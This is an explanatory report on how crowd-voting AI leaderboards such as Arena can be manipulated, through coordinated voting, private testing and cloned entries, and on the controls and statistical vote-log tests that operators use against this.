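Ten per cent of the votes on Arena's text board would be about 924,000, so gains this large are realistic only on smaller boards. The main results also assume that the voters identify models correctly, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not test coordinated voting on a live ranking.

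### The cost of a campaign

Since an operator can't prevent model identification, the practical aim is to make planned votes expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the cost in one formula:

cost = (accounts needed × price of an account) + (actions × cost of each action) + cost of learning to identify the model

The number of accounts needed for coordinated voting is the total number of prompts or votes, whichever is limited, divided by the limit per account and rounded up.

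Without any controls, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing. The last part is then the only significant cost, and the researchers estimated it at $440 at most.

The table applies the formula to moving a model from second place to first, which took 696 votes in the simulation described earlier. It compares an established model, which needed 45,000 prompts, with a new one that appears in one in five comparisons and needs about 3,500. The $440 and the $2.20 for a new question come from the paper. The prices of an account and a bot check are illustrative round numbers.

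| Control | Established model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | $440 |
| Login, $1 per account, 100 prompts each | $890 | $475 |
| Login, $1 per account, 10 prompts each | $4,940 | $790 |
| Bot check on every vote, 1 cent each | $447 | $447 |
| Bot check on every prompt, 1 cent each | $890 | $475 |
| New question for every prompt, $2.20 each | $99,000 | $7,700 |

This kind of campaign submits about 65 prompts for every vote, so a control on each prompt would burden it about 65 times as much as the same control on each vote. An honest visitor who votes on most comparisons would hardly notice the difference.

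All controls on prompts are also much weaker for a new model, because the site shows it more often. The real cost would be even lower, since a new model needs fewer than 696 votes.

### Discarding answers that reveal a name

The easiest way to identify a model is to ask it. Most of the models that Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested gave their own name or their maker's more than 90% of the time in response to a well-chosen question. The models usually gave only the family name, such as Llama, without the version.

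Arena discards votes on answers that contain a model's name. Honest visitors lose only an occasional vote, when a model introduces itself unprompted. A campaign therefore has to identify models by their writing style, which the rule doesn't hide. The $440 cost comes from identifying models this way.

### Requiring an account

A login requirement makes each extra voter cost something. An account that requires a phone number or an established social media profile costs more to set up than one that requires only an email address. Most honest visitors already have one of these, so they spend no money.

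Voters who have to sign up lose some privacy, and that can change the ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use an arena differently when they are no longer anonymous. Someone might stop asking about a medical problem or a dispute at work, so the arena would test models on a narrower mix of questions. Casual visitors may also leave rather than sign up, which would raise the share of enthusiasts among the voters.

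TTS Arena, a site where visitors compare computer-generated voices, has stricter rules than most. Its *Voting* page says visitors must sign in with a Hugging Face account that is at least 30 days old. The age requirement prevents someone who decides to interfere with next week's launch from creating new accounts in time. Scale AI's limit of one verified account per person is stricter, but easier to enforce for a company that already pays those people for other work.

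### Checking for bots

Bot checks are meant to separate people from software. Some run in the background, and others ask the visitor to solve a puzzle, usually called a CAPTCHA. Services that solve these puzzles automatically charge for each one, so a check adds a small cost to every action.

At a cent per check, 45,000 prompts would cost $450, which might deter a hobbyist but not a company promoting a product. Visible puzzles also annoy honest visitors, and an arena that required one before every prompt would probably lose many of them. Checks that run in the background are less of a burden, but they sometimes block honest visitors.

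In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated prompts to the live site, and its checks did not block them. The test was too small to show whether thousands of automated votes would have counted.

### Limiting prompts and votes

Rate limits force a campaign to use more accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the behaviour of ordinary users, for instance their median number of actions. The median is probably too strict, since up to half of honest users would exceed it.

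The average user casts only a few votes, so a limit of 20 prompts a day would affect few visitors. A campaign that needed 45,000 prompts would use 2,250 daily allowances, which would take about 320 accounts over a week or 75 over a month. A daily limit therefore hinders a rushed campaign, such as one meant to influence a launch, more than a slow one. A limit on each account's total counted votes would require the same number of accounts however long the campaign lasted, but it would exclude the arena's most loyal voters.

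The limit has to apply to prompts. If it applied only to votes, 35 daily allowances would cover all 696 of them.

Min and colleagues describe a daily limit on votes from each internet address on Chatbot Arena. Address limits work without logins, but everyone on a shared network, such as a university's, has to share one limit.

### Limiting comparisons without a vote

Fleisig and colleagues propose that arenas limit how many comparisons a visitor can view without voting. Someone who votes only when the target model appears skips more than 98% of comparisons, which very few honest visitors would do.

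The evidence on how much it would help to require a vote in every comparison is mixed. Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated voters trying to lift Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first. The voters needed between 192,000 and 206,000 prompts whether they skipped comparisons that didn't include the model, voted on them at random or called them ties, so having to vote didn't slow them down.

Min and colleagues found a larger effect. In their simulation, target models rose about 5 places when attackers skipped the other comparisons, 2 when they voted "tie" and 2 or 3 when they voted at random. Their targets were lower in the ranking, where extra ties probably helped the models below them catch up.

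In either case, this control doesn't affect groups that vote on every comparison, and those groups made the largest gains. It might even push other groups to do the same. More reliably, it makes each account leave a longer voting record for the operator to examine.

Honest visitors sometimes skip a vote because they can't judge the answers. If the site requires a vote, some will choose at random, which adds noise. A generous limit on skips, such as half of an account's comparisons, would avoid most of this because almost no ordinary visitor would reach it.

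### Rejecting repeated questions

Rejecting repeated prompts, or giving them less weight, is the control in the table that costs an attacker the most. A program that identifies a model from its answers to one prompt may not work on another, so Huang, Nasr and colleagues assume that a campaign would have to spend $2.20 per prompt to collect new sample answers from about 30 models.

That estimate is probably too high. In tests by Min and colleagues, a program trained on one set of questions could also identify models from their answers to new ones, and the simulated campaigns still worked. If one round of preparation is enough for many questions, attackers avoid most of the $99,000 cost. The rule is still worth having because honest visitors lose only some votes on greetings and other stock prompts, which are of little use for judging a model's quality anyway.

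Visitors to TTS Arena can type their own line, but their votes change the public ratings only if they use an unaltered line from the site's own pool. This prevents strategic prompting and stops voters from choosing text that makes a model easy to identify. The same rule would have a serious drawback in a text arena, because the ranking would no longer test models on the questions people bring to it.

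### Arena's current controls

The fullest public account of Arena's controls is the July 2025 conference version of *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. It was written with Arena staff and separates the controls already running from those still to come.

| Control | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bot protection by the security company Cloudflare | In place |
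| Detection of malicious users | In place |
| Rate limits | In place |
| Google's reCAPTCHA bot check | Being added |
| Login | Being added |

Arena has published less since then. LMArena's older *Chatbot Arena Policy* is now marked as out of date. Arena's current rules contain nothing about login, bot checks or vote limits, and neither did the April 2026 version. The most closely related clause covers adjusting how often models appear. In November 2026 Arena's home page offered free accounts, but the rules don't require voters to have one.

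The older controls are probably still running, since Arena had no obvious reason to drop them. But outsiders can't confirm that, or find out whether the two newer ones apply to every vote. Arena may be keeping quiet to avoid helping attackers. That would be a good reason not to publish the exact limits, but Arena could still list the controls or report how many votes each one removes.

### Known attacks

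Huang, Nasr and colleagues' January 2025 paper included a note from Chatbot Arena that the site was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. The researchers had told the site about the weakness in August 2024, and Min and colleagues had reported theirs that September.

In at least one case, an anonymous forum user publicly claimed to have swung Arena's ranking with automated votes and won bets on the result. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena's team replied that a simple script could not defeat its protections, and that someone whose votes it filtered out might not notice. The post was later removed. As forum users quoted it, the reply described the site's general defences but did not include a check of the votes in question. The ranking may have moved in the user's favour by chance, so the claim remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

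No arena appears to have publicly confirmed a successful vote-manipulation campaign, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. In the simulations, 696 votes out of about 1.7 million were enough to change the leader, and a company that paid for such votes would have good reason to hide it.

Betting gives people a reason to manipulate the ranking, whether or not that user succeeded. In January 2025, Mousterou, who works on AI and finance, pointed out that the betting site Polymarket was using Chatbot Arena's ranking to settle bets on which AI model would be top at the end of the month. A bettor's needs differ from a company's because, as Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* explains, the false figure only has to last until the bet settles. Castle sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but its reasoning is sound.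 If an operator removes bad votes after the bet settles, the ranking recovers but the bettor keeps the money. Screening votes before they count would prevent this, as would settling bets on an average over several weeks.

Castle also points out that a bettor has to expect a profit. The bettor must pay for accounts, software and the bet itself, and the operator might filter out the votes. Controls that raise the cost of a campaign from $440 to several thousand dollars could therefore deter many bettors, particularly in small markets.

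The added cost of coordinated voting would not deter an AI company, which can gain far more from a higher rank. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop an attacker with enough money, who could hire many real people to vote. These people would pass a bot check, use their own accounts and stay within any reasonable vote limit. The leaderboard's operator could then detect them only by the pattern of their votes.

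## Screening the vote log for coordinated voters

People hired to vote for a model can get past logins and rate limits, so an operator also has to examine the votes after they arrive. An arena's log records the models compared, the visitor's prompt and their vote. The operator can search it for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's, and researchers have published two tests for this.

### Comparing an account with earlier voters

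Chiang and colleagues described the older test in 2024. It codes each vote as a number, for instance 1 if the model listed first in the record wins, 0 if it loses and something in between for a tie. Each vote then gets a p-value, which measures how unusual it is among earlier votes on the same two models:

p = (1 + earlier votes on the pair that were at least as high) / (1 + all earlier votes on the pair)

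Suppose the first model won 100 of its 999 earlier comparisons with the second and never tied. A new vote for it has a p-value of 101 / 1,000, or about 0.1. The software combines an account's p-values by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

After j votes, the software compares M with a chi-square distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, which has an average of 2j. It flags the account if the probability of an M that high by chance is below α/5, where α is the false alarm rate the operator accepts. The division by five allows for the five checks the software makes on each account. It makes them at random points in the first 100 votes so that voters can't time their good behavior to the checks. Ten votes like the one above give an M of 46. With α at 0.1, the limit for M after ten votes is 35, so a check then would flag the account.

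In the conference version of their paper, Chiang and colleagues report trying the test on 25 accounts they had picked by hand for repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary accounts.

| α | Anomalous accounts flagged | Ordinary accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| 0.3 | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The paper gives a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure matches the share of flagged accounts that were anomalous (13 of 14). The stricter setting caught only about half of the anomalous accounts, and the ones it missed behaved oddly only some of the time. The trial was small and tested spam, which is much easier to spot than a coordinated campaign.

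The formula always gives a vote coded 0 a p-value of 1, since every earlier vote was at least that high. The test therefore misses half of all surprising votes unless the operator runs it again with the models in reverse order.

The test also works poorly when two models are closely matched, so it protects the bottom of a leaderboard much better than the top. M overtakes the limit only if it grows by more than 2 per vote, which requires that fewer than 37% of earlier voters made the same choice. When two models are equally good and a third of the votes are ties, as in Arena's records, each model wins about a third. Someone who always voted for one of them would add 2.2 to M per vote and need about 450 votes to reach the limit, long after the checks stop. Someone who always voted for a weak model that wins a quarter of its comparisons would reach the limit after about 35 votes.

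*SciArena* (2025), which describes an arena for answers based on scientific papers, uses the same test. Chiang and colleagues suggest a more rigorous approach for future work, but the versions of it they tried detected too little.

### Comparing an account with the ranking

The test in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* uses the models' scores instead of the earlier votes on each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that an ordinary voter would cast each of the account's votes. The software multiplies these probabilities and converts the product into a single number:

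L = P(vote 1) × P(vote 2) × … × P(vote n)

T = −2 ln L

Unlikely votes make T larger. To judge whether an account's T is unusually high, the software simulates many ordinary voters and calculates T for each one. The account's p-value is the share of simulated voters whose T is at least as high, and the software flags the account if that share is below 1%.

The test needs a fairly long voting record. Suppose ordinary voters choose the favourite in 70% of an account's comparisons, while the account's owner votes at random.

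| Votes cast | Favourites an ordinary voter would choose | Flagged if the account chose at most | Chance of flagging the random voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 8 | 25% |
| 50 | 35 | 26 | 66% |
| 100 | 70 | 58 | 96% |

The test works only for the most active accounts, because most visitors cast only a few votes. It also flags only votes that are too surprising, so someone who always votes for the favourite passes easily.

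Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that the test detects an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent. An attacker who follows the public ranking in those comparisons easily avoids it. As a remedy, the researchers suggest adding random noise to the scores before publishing them. Attackers who copy the published ranking would then vote slightly differently from honest visitors, and the operator could test for that difference:

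ratio = P(votes if the voter follows the published scores) / P(votes if the voter follows the true scores)

In their experiments, more noise made attackers easier to detect but also distorted the published ranking. That is a poor tradeoff for an arena, since people come for the ranking. Even a few points of noise would scramble the order of the leading models. Anyone could also refit approximate scores from the votes Arena releases.

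### How filters did in simulations

Min and colleagues tested three kinds of filter against their simulated campaigns. The simplest looks for accounts that make the same choice many times in a row. It is suited to detecting attackers who abstain until the target model appears. If the target is in only one comparison out of 65, about one wait in five lasts more than 100 comparisons. Discarding an account's next 200 votes after 100 identical choices removed about 80% of the campaign's gain in rank. Ordinary voters would rarely trigger this filter, so an operator loses little by adopting it, but an attacker can evade it by varying the choices.

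The likelihood test caught attackers who varied their choices at random and those who used the full vote record to choose every vote. Attackers using a version of the second strategy that needs only the public scores were hard to detect even when they didn't try to hide. When attackers using the full record mixed in some ordinary votes, most escaped detection and lost little of their gain.

Both of these filters judge accounts, so a campaign can also escape them by spreading its votes over many accounts. Min and colleagues therefore tried a filter that judges each vote separately. It discards a vote if the losing model's expected probability of winning was above a set threshold. The table shows how many places the target models gained from 20,000 planned votes.

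| Discard votes against a favourite with a win chance above | Target's comparisons only | Every comparison, using the full record | Every comparison, using public scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Even the strictest setting left the stronger strategies with more than half of their gain. That setting would also keep every vote between the leading twenty models, because a 70% win chance requires a lead of 147 points and those models are much closer than that.

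The filter also distorts honest results. If voters prefer model A to model B 75% of the time, a 70% threshold discards every new vote for B and keeps every new vote for A. A then wins every new vote that is kept, which pushes the two scores further apart. It would also be hard for a new model to recover from an early score that was too low by chance, because the filter would discard its most surprising wins.

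### Why most flagged accounts are honest

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when coordinated voters are rare. Suppose an arena has 100,000 honest accounts and 200 coordinated ones, and its test catches 80% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The test flags 160 coordinated accounts and 1,000 honest ones, so only about one in seven flagged accounts is coordinated.

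The table repeats the calculation with other error rates, including those from Chiang and colleagues' small trial. The trial's rates are for spammers, so they are only a rough guide for coordinated voters.

| Test | Honest accounts flagged | Coordinated accounts flagged | Coordinated share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, 80% detection | 1,000 | 160 | 14% |
| 0.1% false alarms, 80% detection | 100 | 160 | 62% |
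| Chiang and colleagues, α = 0.1 | 4,000 | 104 | 2.5% |
| Chiang and colleagues, α = 0.3 | 32,000 | 168 | 0.5% |

In the trial, 13 of the 14 accounts flagged at the stricter setting were anomalous. That share was high because half of the accounts tested were anomalous. On a real site, where anomalous accounts are much rarer, only 1 in 40 flagged accounts would be anomalous at the same error rates.

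Discarding 1,000 honest accounts out of 100,000 matters because the test picks people with unusual preferences rather than a random sample. They may speak a language that few other visitors use, or ask about a subject on which the models rank differently than usual. Deleting their votes moves the ranking towards the majority's taste, which is the opposite of what group weighting is meant to do. An operator can reduce this problem by comparing each account with voters who use the same language and ask similar questions.

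A flag is therefore a reason to look further. Suppose the operator checks the 1,160 flagged accounts against different evidence, such as their creation dates, and this check has the same error rates. About 10 honest accounts and 128 coordinated ones would remain flagged, so 93% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the two checks wrongly flag mostly different accounts. A second test based on the same votes would wrongly flag many of the same accounts.

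The two checks together miss 72 of the 200 coordinated accounts. If the campaign cast 696 votes for one model, about 250 would remain in the log. For a model with 20,000 comparisons, those votes would still raise its rating by about 4 points.

### Looking for groups and bursts

A campaign that gives each account only a few votes can't be detected from any single account. Suppose 200 accounts each vote three times on a model that normally wins half its comparisons, and the model wins 95% of these votes. One in eight honest voters would choose the model all three times, so no single account looks odd. But together the accounts gave the model 570 wins out of 600, when about 300 would be expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 12, so the excess is 22 standard deviations.

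The operator has to define the groups without looking at the votes, because accounts grouped by voting for the same model will always seem to agree. It is better to group accounts that share a sign-up date, a network or unusually similar prompts. An operator who tests 10,000 such groups should require much stronger evidence for each one, roughly five standard deviations instead of two or three. The group in the example would still pass that threshold.

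A group that stands out may still be honest. If a newspaper recommends an arena to its readers, 200 people with similar tastes may join on the same day. To tell them from a campaign, the operator can look at comparisons that don't include the group's favourite model. A campaign may use these to vote against the models ranked just above its favourite, which shared taste gives people no reason to do.

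Fleisig and colleagues propose applying this idea to single accounts by flagging voters whose votes always raise the same model. An honest person's votes on unrelated models should raise it about as often as they lower it. An account with 20 honest votes has about a one in a million chance of raising a given model every time. With 427 models to check, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 1 in 2,500 per account, so 5,000 such accounts would produce about two. Fleisig and colleagues did not test the check, and they note that it would miss people who manipulate only some of their votes and groups that split the manipulation among themselves.

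The timing of votes can expose a coordinated campaign even when no single account looks suspicious. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) recommends watching for sudden increases in votes that favour particular models. This should work well for AI models because a fixed model's win rate against the same opponents should stay about the same from week to week.

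Suppose a model collects 270 votes a day and wins half of them. If a campaign adds 200 wins in one day, the model wins 335 of 470 comparisons, about nine standard deviations above the expected 235. If the campaign spreads those wins over five weeks, the excess is only about two standard deviations, which is easy to mistake for chance. A slow campaign could therefore go undetected, but one that has to move the ranking during a launch or before a bet settles is easier to detect. A change in the mix of questions can also produce an unusual day, so the operator should adjust for language and subject before treating it as evidence of manipulation.

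### Contests that found irregular votes

Arenas have no confirmed campaign to learn from, but broadcasters have found irregular votes in several contests.

In May 2022, Eurovision's voting partner noticed a pattern in the jury votes for the second semi-final. According to Eurovisionworld's *Here is the proof of the Eurovision voting scandal* (2022), the partner compared the juries from Azerbaijan, Georgia, Montenegro, Poland, Romania and San Marino with the other 15 juries that voted. ESCXTRA's *EBU reveals Eurovision 2022 irregular voting patterns* (2022) reports that four of the six juries had put the other five countries in their top five places.

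A jury that ranked its 17 songs at random would do that once in 6,188 times, so chance can't explain four such juries. Song quality is an unlikely reason too. OnEurope's *EBU says more on rigged voting at 2022 Eurovision* reports that the other 15 juries ranked five of the six countries outside their top eight. Shared culture is also unlikely, since Georgia and Azerbaijan are the only neighbours among the six.

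The EBU removed the six juries' votes from both the semi-final and the final and replaced them with calculated results. An independent monitor had agreed that the pattern was irregular. ESCBeat's *The EBU Released an Official Statement Regarding Irregular Voting Patterns* (2022) notes that some of the broadcasters, including those of Azerbaijan and Romania, asked for explanations. The EBU published the details five days after the final. Ukraine won by 165 points, and the six juries could have changed its lead over the runner-up by at most 144, so they did not decide the winner.

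In April 2019, the daughter of a famous singer won the final of The Voice Kids, a singing contest on Russia's Channel One, with more than half of the phone vote. Many viewers complained, and Channel One hired the security company Group-IB to examine the records. Group-IB found that about 300 phone numbers had sent more than 8,000 text messages for one contestant, or about 27 each on average. Channel One annulled the result.

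This campaign was detectable from the phone records because it used so few numbers. If 8,000 numbers had sent one message each, the company would have needed other evidence, such as how people had bought the numbers. Channel One also had to throw out a whole final, whereas an arena can delete the suspicious votes and refit the ranking.

In South Korea, the organisers themselves were responsible for the manipulation. Viewers of Produce 101, a series on the music channel Mnet, voted for the members of new pop groups. After the final of the fourth season in July 2019, fans noticed that the same gap of 29,978 votes separated several pairs of contestants with adjacent ranks. The published totals were also almost exact multiples of about 7,494.44. The top two contestants had 1,334,011 and 1,304,033 votes, about 178 and 174 times that number.

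Real votes don't fall into such a pattern. The pattern suggests that someone started from rounded percentages and calculated the votes from them. Mnet first blamed rounding, then asked the police to investigate. The investigation found that producers had manipulated results in all four seasons. The group from the fourth season disbanded in January 2020, and a court sentenced the lead producer to two years in prison that May.

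No test of individual voters could have found this, because the false numbers were added after the public had voted. Fans found it only because Mnet had published exact totals rather than just the order of the contestants.

### What to keep, what to publish and who should check

Screening first requires a complete log. For every comparison, the operator should store the time, the account, the two models, which side each was on, the prompt and the vote. The operator should also store skipped comparisons, since selective voting is visible only there. When a filter discards a vote, the operator should mark it and keep it in the log, so that it can be restored if the filter was wrong. Prompts and network addresses can identify people, so the operator can replace addresses with codes and limit who sees the rest.

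As with group weights, the operator should choose the tests and thresholds before looking at the results. The operator should test accounts, groups and each model's daily results, because each kind of test can find campaigns that the others miss. The operator can keep suspicious votes out of the ranking until someone has reviewed them.

The operator should then publish how many accounts and votes it removed, which models those votes favoured, and each affected model's score with and without them. If the ranking is the same either way, readers needn't worry much about whether the filter was right. If it changes, the order depends on a judgement about which voters were honest. The operator can publish all this without revealing its exact thresholds.

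An operator also can't be the only judge of its own count, as Produce 101 showed, and outside approval doesn't always catch errors. In 2019 the EBU dismissed the Belarusian jury for revealing its semi-final votes, and Eurovision's voting partner calculated a substitute result for the final. The auditor Ernst & Young approved that result, but EBU (2019) then reported that a human error had made the figures wrong.

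An outside checker should therefore recalculate the ranking from the raw log instead of reviewing the operator's summary. Outsiders can rerun Arena's code only on the votes Arena releases, but a checker bound by confidentiality could use the full log. The checker could also add simulated campaigns to a copy of the log and count how many the filters catch. That would replace the 80% detection rate assumed above with a measured one.

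## Setting rules for the companies that enter models

Screening the vote log can expose people who coordinate their votes, but not a company that raises its model's rank through its choice of entries, because every vote on those entries may be honest. Only the arena's rules on entries can limit that, starting with the rules on unreleased models.

### Why the best of many tests looks too good

In private testing, a company runs unreleased models in an arena and sees the results before deciding what to publish. LMArena says this helps developers experiment and learn what to release, which is a sensible purpose, but it can distort the scores that appear on the leaderboard.

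Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 6 points, which takes about 3,300 comparisons per version. The scores will still differ by luck, and the company will naturally pick the version that scores highest. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the centre, so that version will look about 9 points better than it is.

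The table gives the expected luck, in points, for other numbers of equal versions.

| Versions tested | 1,000 comparisons each | 3,300 each | 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 12 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 13 | 8 |

On Arena's text board of 22 November 2026, 9 points were worth more than seven places between sixth and fifteenth.

In practice, versions usually differ a little in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score partly rewards real differences. If the true scores of the ten versions also have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard deviation of the measured scores is about 8.5, and the best-scoring version looks 13 points better than the average one. Half of that lead is real and half is luck, so an operator only needs to remove the half due to luck.

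If the arena calculates the published score only from votes cast after the company has made its choice, the expected luck in that score is zero, as Hays and colleagues point out. If the arena also counts the test votes, new votes only dilute the luck. After 3,300 test votes and 2,000 new ones, about 6 of the 9 points remain. Bringing the remainder below 1 point requires about 30,000 new votes, which would take almost four months at the 270 votes a day that Claude Fable 5 collected in the summer of 2026.

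### An audit of Arena and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how much companies had used private testing on Arena. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They combined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, with about 5,800 comparisons they collected from the live site in early 2025.

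In that live sample, the researchers found 27 private versions from Meta, all in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the board for models that read images. They found no private versions from any university lab and concluded that only some developers knew they could test this way.

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had tested nothing privately before it began experiments for the study. Both accounts can be true, since a policy open to every developer still favours those that know about it and have dozens of versions to test.

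The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains by testing several versions. Singh and colleagues could not see Meta's private scores, so they simulated the effect. In their main text, they report that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, but in a summary box they put the gain at about 100 points for only ten versions. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

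Arena is right that the result depends on the assumed spread. The highest of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the centre, so a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Luck alone would produce that much spread only if each version had about 165 comparisons, and Arena collects at least 1,000. A 50-point gain is therefore plausible only if voters really like some versions much better than others, in which case the company has earned part of it.

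But even Arena's own figure of 11 points equals the gap between sixth and fifteenth place on the board of 22 November 2026. It is also close to the 14 points calculated above for 50 versions with 3,000 comparisons each. At the time of the audit, Arena also counted votes from private testing towards the 2,000 a model needed to be listed. If Meta's 27 versions had been equally good, with 2,000 votes each, the top-scoring one would have scored about 15 points too high.

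Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site. In March 2025 they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were within the expected noise. That is correct, since the margin on the difference was about 30 points, but it doesn't address the complaint that a company able to choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one, which in this test would have placed the model ahead of four more competitors.

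The team also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap slightly exceeds the margin of about 34 points, so part of it was probably real.

### Who gets the voters' questions

Private testing also gives companies data, because a company that runs its own model for an arena sees every question the site sends to it. Entering more versions brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of the prompts with one version in the arena and 19.4% with three.

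"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data from Chatbot Arena and Google's received 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received another 8.9%. Differences in how often the site showed each model contributed to the gap. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

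Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the researchers had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The dispute is mostly about how to classify these models, since the paper's two categories of open model add up to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors prefer that, and that the largest companies often have several of the best. This policy is reasonable for visitors, but it gives the companies with the top models the most information about what voters ask.

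That information is useful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps on data mixes with different shares of arena data. An AI judge then compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena.

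| Share of arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain against that one opponent equals about 205 points. The knowledge scores didn't improve, so the models had learned to answer the way arena voters like without learning more facts.

Arena objected that 500 fixed questions and an AI judge do not represent its human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. But that correlation comes from models developed in the ordinary way, and could be weaker for a model trained on the same kind of questions. The experiment is good evidence that arena data helps a small model. A leading company would probably gain much less than 205 points, because it has already trained its models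 to give answers that people like.

Finally, Singh and colleagues complained about models that Arena had stopped showing. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers counted 205 whose share of comparisons had fallen almost to zero. This had happened to 87.8% of models with downloadable weights and 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring a model affects the ranking of those that remain, because its old results stay in the calculation while visitors' questions change. The researchers simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of question. Halfway through, the mix shifted from the first kind to the second. When all four models stayed, the ranking reflected both halves, but when one left at the halfway point, the other three ranked in a different order because its record covered only questions from the first half. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

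### The Llama 4 case and the current rules

Collecting fresh votes removes the effect of luck on a model's score, but it doesn't help when the model a company enters differs from its product. In April 2025, around the launch of Llama 4, Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that this was a customised version optimised for human preference, that Meta should have made this clearer, and that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons for public review and added the version that anyone could download from Hugging Face.

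The voters had done nothing wrong. They preferred the experimental version's answers, and more votes would have confirmed that preference. But the score was useless to someone choosing a model, because they couldn't get the experimental version.

Under Arena's current rules, a company can have a model listed before its full release if visitors can chat with it directly on Arena and the company publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. The company must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate the model. Developers must keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

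The written confirmation covers only this early-release route, and it depends on the company's honesty. An operator could check with the methods that outsiders use to identify models. It would send the same questions to the arena entry and the public version, then test whether a program can tell their answers apart. If the program can, the entry is not the public model, or the company runs it with different settings, such as a different system prompt (a standing instruction that shapes every answer). The rules dated 30 April 2026 let companies choose a system prompt for tests of public models, and the current version no longer mentions this.

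Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has followed some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every test result, with no withdrawals | Companies see private results first and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Cap private versions, for instance at three at a time | No fixed cap; "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No shares set |
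| Show models more often where their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

In its 2025 reply, Arena also promised to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The current rules are stricter, applying a similar label, "preliminary", to every model that a company has tested anonymously, however many versions it tested. But they require "enough" votes instead of 2,000 and don't specify whether the test votes stay in the final score. If they do, a model can lose its label while luck still adds several points to its score.

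### Entering the same model twice

Publishing every result would stop companies from hiding bad scores, but it would not stop them from entering a model more than once. A second entry of the same or nearly the same model is a clone. Hays and colleagues proved that clones can benefit the company that enters them even when every vote is honest and the Bradley-Terry model describes the voters perfectly.

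Hays and colleagues separate two effects of adding a clone. The first is an extra chance at a lucky score. Each entry gets its own random set of votes, and readers notice a company's best-placed model, so the company benefits from whichever entry is luckier. The second is that comparisons with the clone shift everyone's scores slightly, which can help or hurt the company. They show that on a large board with many votes per pair, the second effect becomes small and the first outweighs it.

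The proof requires that the model has some chance of coming first on a leaderboard the company cares about, and that the company isn't already sure to win there. The leaderboard could be narrow, such as a ranking of open or cheap models. The gain can be large. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

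To estimate the effect of cloning on Arena, Hays and colleagues treated its published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true scores and simulated honest votes. They then added one to five clones of each model in turn and recorded the rank of the best-placed copy. Some models rose seven places or more with a single clone. On the boards for expert questions, coding and longer conversations, the largest average gains from one clone were around eight places.

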